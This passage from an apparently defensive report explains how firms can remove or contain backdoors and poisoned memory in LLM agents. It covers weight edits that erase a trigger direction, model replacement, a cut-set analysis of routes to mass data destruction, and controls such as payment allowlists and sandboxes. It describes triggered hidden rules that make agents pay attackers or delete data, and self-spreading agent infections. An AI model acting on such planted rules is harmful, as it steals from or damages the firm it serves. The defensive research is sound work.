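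Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got good results with less knowledge, as the defender knew neither the trigger nor the hidden action. Their agents used tools for tasks such as banking. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the second backdoor's action, so a defender should make that action harmless.

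Training away the second backdoor also brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Models with several original backdoors were harder to clean. Planting a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals, but directly removing one of the originals brought the success rates of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements.

The backdoored models wrote a set phrase when they recognised a trigger, which let Huang and colleagues measure recognition separately from action. This phrase may have helped the defence, and a real attacker would have no reason to include it. One cleaned model behaved normally but still showed traces of trigger recognition in its middle layers.

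If the firm knows the trigger, it can edit the weights directly. The invoice firm may be in this position, because the odd word is in its log. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and subtract the average activations. After a small adjustment, this gives a direction *b* for the backdoor. They then change the matrix *W*, through which a layer writes its results, to

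$$
W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b
$$

The columns of *R* are four directions linked to the model's refusal of harmful requests, and *I* is the identity matrix. After the edit, the layer no longer writes anything along *b*, but what it writes along the refusal directions stays the same. Protecting these directions matters because *b* overlaps with them. In one test, removing *b* without this protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points, while the full method raised it by 6.

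The method Kim and colleagues tested cut the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% on a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% on a Qwen model, both with 4 billion parameters. General ability fell by less than 1%. Fine-tuning on clean data left average success rates of 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The method did worst when the hidden action was a refusal, with up to 15.5% of attacks still working. It completely removed a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code, but Kim and colleagues did not test a backdoor that changes a tool call.

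Together, these results change the picture from 2024. Ordinary safety training remains unreliable, but methods aimed at the backdoor can remove most of it with little downside. A firm still can't use them to certify that a model is clean. The researchers tested only backdoors they had planted, mostly in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the hardened backdoors show that an attacker can prepare for at least one kind of retraining.

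### Replacing the model

Replacing the model is the only sure repair when the trigger is unknown, when there may be a second backdoor, or when even a 1% success rate is too high. The new model has to be clean and not descended from the poisoned one, since merged, compressed and further-trained copies may all contain the same backdoor. The firm should also reinstall the files that come with a model, including its chat template and loading code, because they can contain a backdoor too.

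Replacing the model leaves a poisoned memory in place. That memory may even include wrong payments the old model made, saved as successful examples, so the firm has to clean it before the new model first reads it.

Malicious commands can also persist in an agent's start-up settings. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that spread in May 2026 through about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It changed coding agents' settings to run a command whenever a session began. Replacing the model and clearing the memory would not have removed that command.

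### Which limits stop every route

Because a firm can't be certain that it has found every hidden rule, it also needs limits that work while one is still present. Matsuoka analyses which limits are sufficient, using a scenario in which many agents contain the same dormant rule and destroy data when a trigger arrives. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete scenario. Six conditions have to hold on every route to the disaster:

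| Condition | Meaning | Equivalent in the invoice theft |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | A malicious conditional rule is present | The rule is in the memory or the weights |
| *D* | The rule lasts until the attacker needs it | Nobody clears the memory or replaces the model |
| *T* | The trigger arrives | An invoice contains the odd word |
| *A* | The harness allows the action | The payment tool runs the call |
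| *W* | A valuable target is within reach | The tool can pay the attacker's account |
| *U* | Detection, containment and recovery fail | Nobody stops or recovers the payments |

The rule also has to affect many agents. It can spread with a popular model or extension (*R*<sub>I</sub>), or an attacker can plant it in agents already in use (*R*<sub>S</sub>). Both routes need a way to send the trigger to many agents (*R*<sub>T</sub>). On a third route, infected agents pass the attack to one another (*R*<sub>P</sub>). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the disaster requires

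$$
I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U \wedge \big[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\big]
$$

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if leaving any one of them in place would reopen a route. Matsuoka derives these minimal cut sets:

- any one of *I*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *W* and *U*
- *R*<sub>T</sub> and *R*<sub>P</sub> together
- *R*<sub>I</sub>, *R*<sub>S</sub> and *R*<sub>P</sub> together

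Scanning models before release can block *R*<sub>I</sub>, but an attacker could still poison a shared memory later. Controlling memory writes as well would block *R*<sub>S</sub>, but infected agents could still pass the attack on. The firm therefore needs both of these controls and a third to stop that spread, unless it can block triggers and contact between agents instead.

For a single invoice agent, spread is not a concern, and removing any one of the six conditions is enough. Blocking *I*, *D* or *T* is harder because it requires recognising malicious content, which filters and scanners do imperfectly. Ordinary security controls can block *A*, *W* or *U* without anyone knowing what the hidden rule is. But a control that works 95% of the time does not remove a condition, and neither does a permission list that the model itself interprets.

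### Permissions, approval, isolation and backups

The strongest limit for the invoice agent is a program outside the model that lets the payment tool pay only accounts in the supplier register. The agent must not be able to edit the register. The program would then reject a payment to any other account, whether false records in memory or a poisoned model caused it. The agent could still choose the wrong listed account or pay too much, so the program should also check amounts against purchase orders.

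Preventing data theft requires a similar separation. Matsuoka recommends that no single agent run have both free access to secrets and a free choice of where to send data, the combination that the Back-Reveal attack needs.

A person can approve the tool calls that fixed rules can't settle. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments a month, 15 of them to new or changed accounts. Someone who has to approve all 1,000 will soon approve them without checking. If only the 15 need approval, that person has time to telephone each supplier. The approval screen should show the requested account number next to the one in the register.

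Isolation limits what a compromised agent can change. Matsuoka reports on *AgentWorm*, a 2026 study in which one message could make an agent rewrite its own start-up file and infect other agents. Running the agent in a disposable sandbox, which kept it from changing the real file, stopped the full attack chain in every test. The most specific written warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

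For agents that can delete files, the firm needs backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, with at least one copy offline. These backups would let the firm recover deleted files, though they wouldn't prevent the deletion. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. According to Matsuoka, the instruction failed only because of a syntax error. Backups can't reverse payments, but a two-day hold on transfers to new accounts would give the firm time to cancel them.

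All of these limits make the agent less useful. A new supplier has to wait until someone adds it to the register, and an agent in a disposable sandbox can't keep improvements to its own settings. According to Matsuoka, CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard agent benchmark with its security guarantee in place. An unprotected agent would also fail some tasks, so not all of the remaining 33% is due to the guarantee. Matsuoka also warns that people will disable a control that blocks most legitimate work, bypass it, or grant broad exceptions to it.
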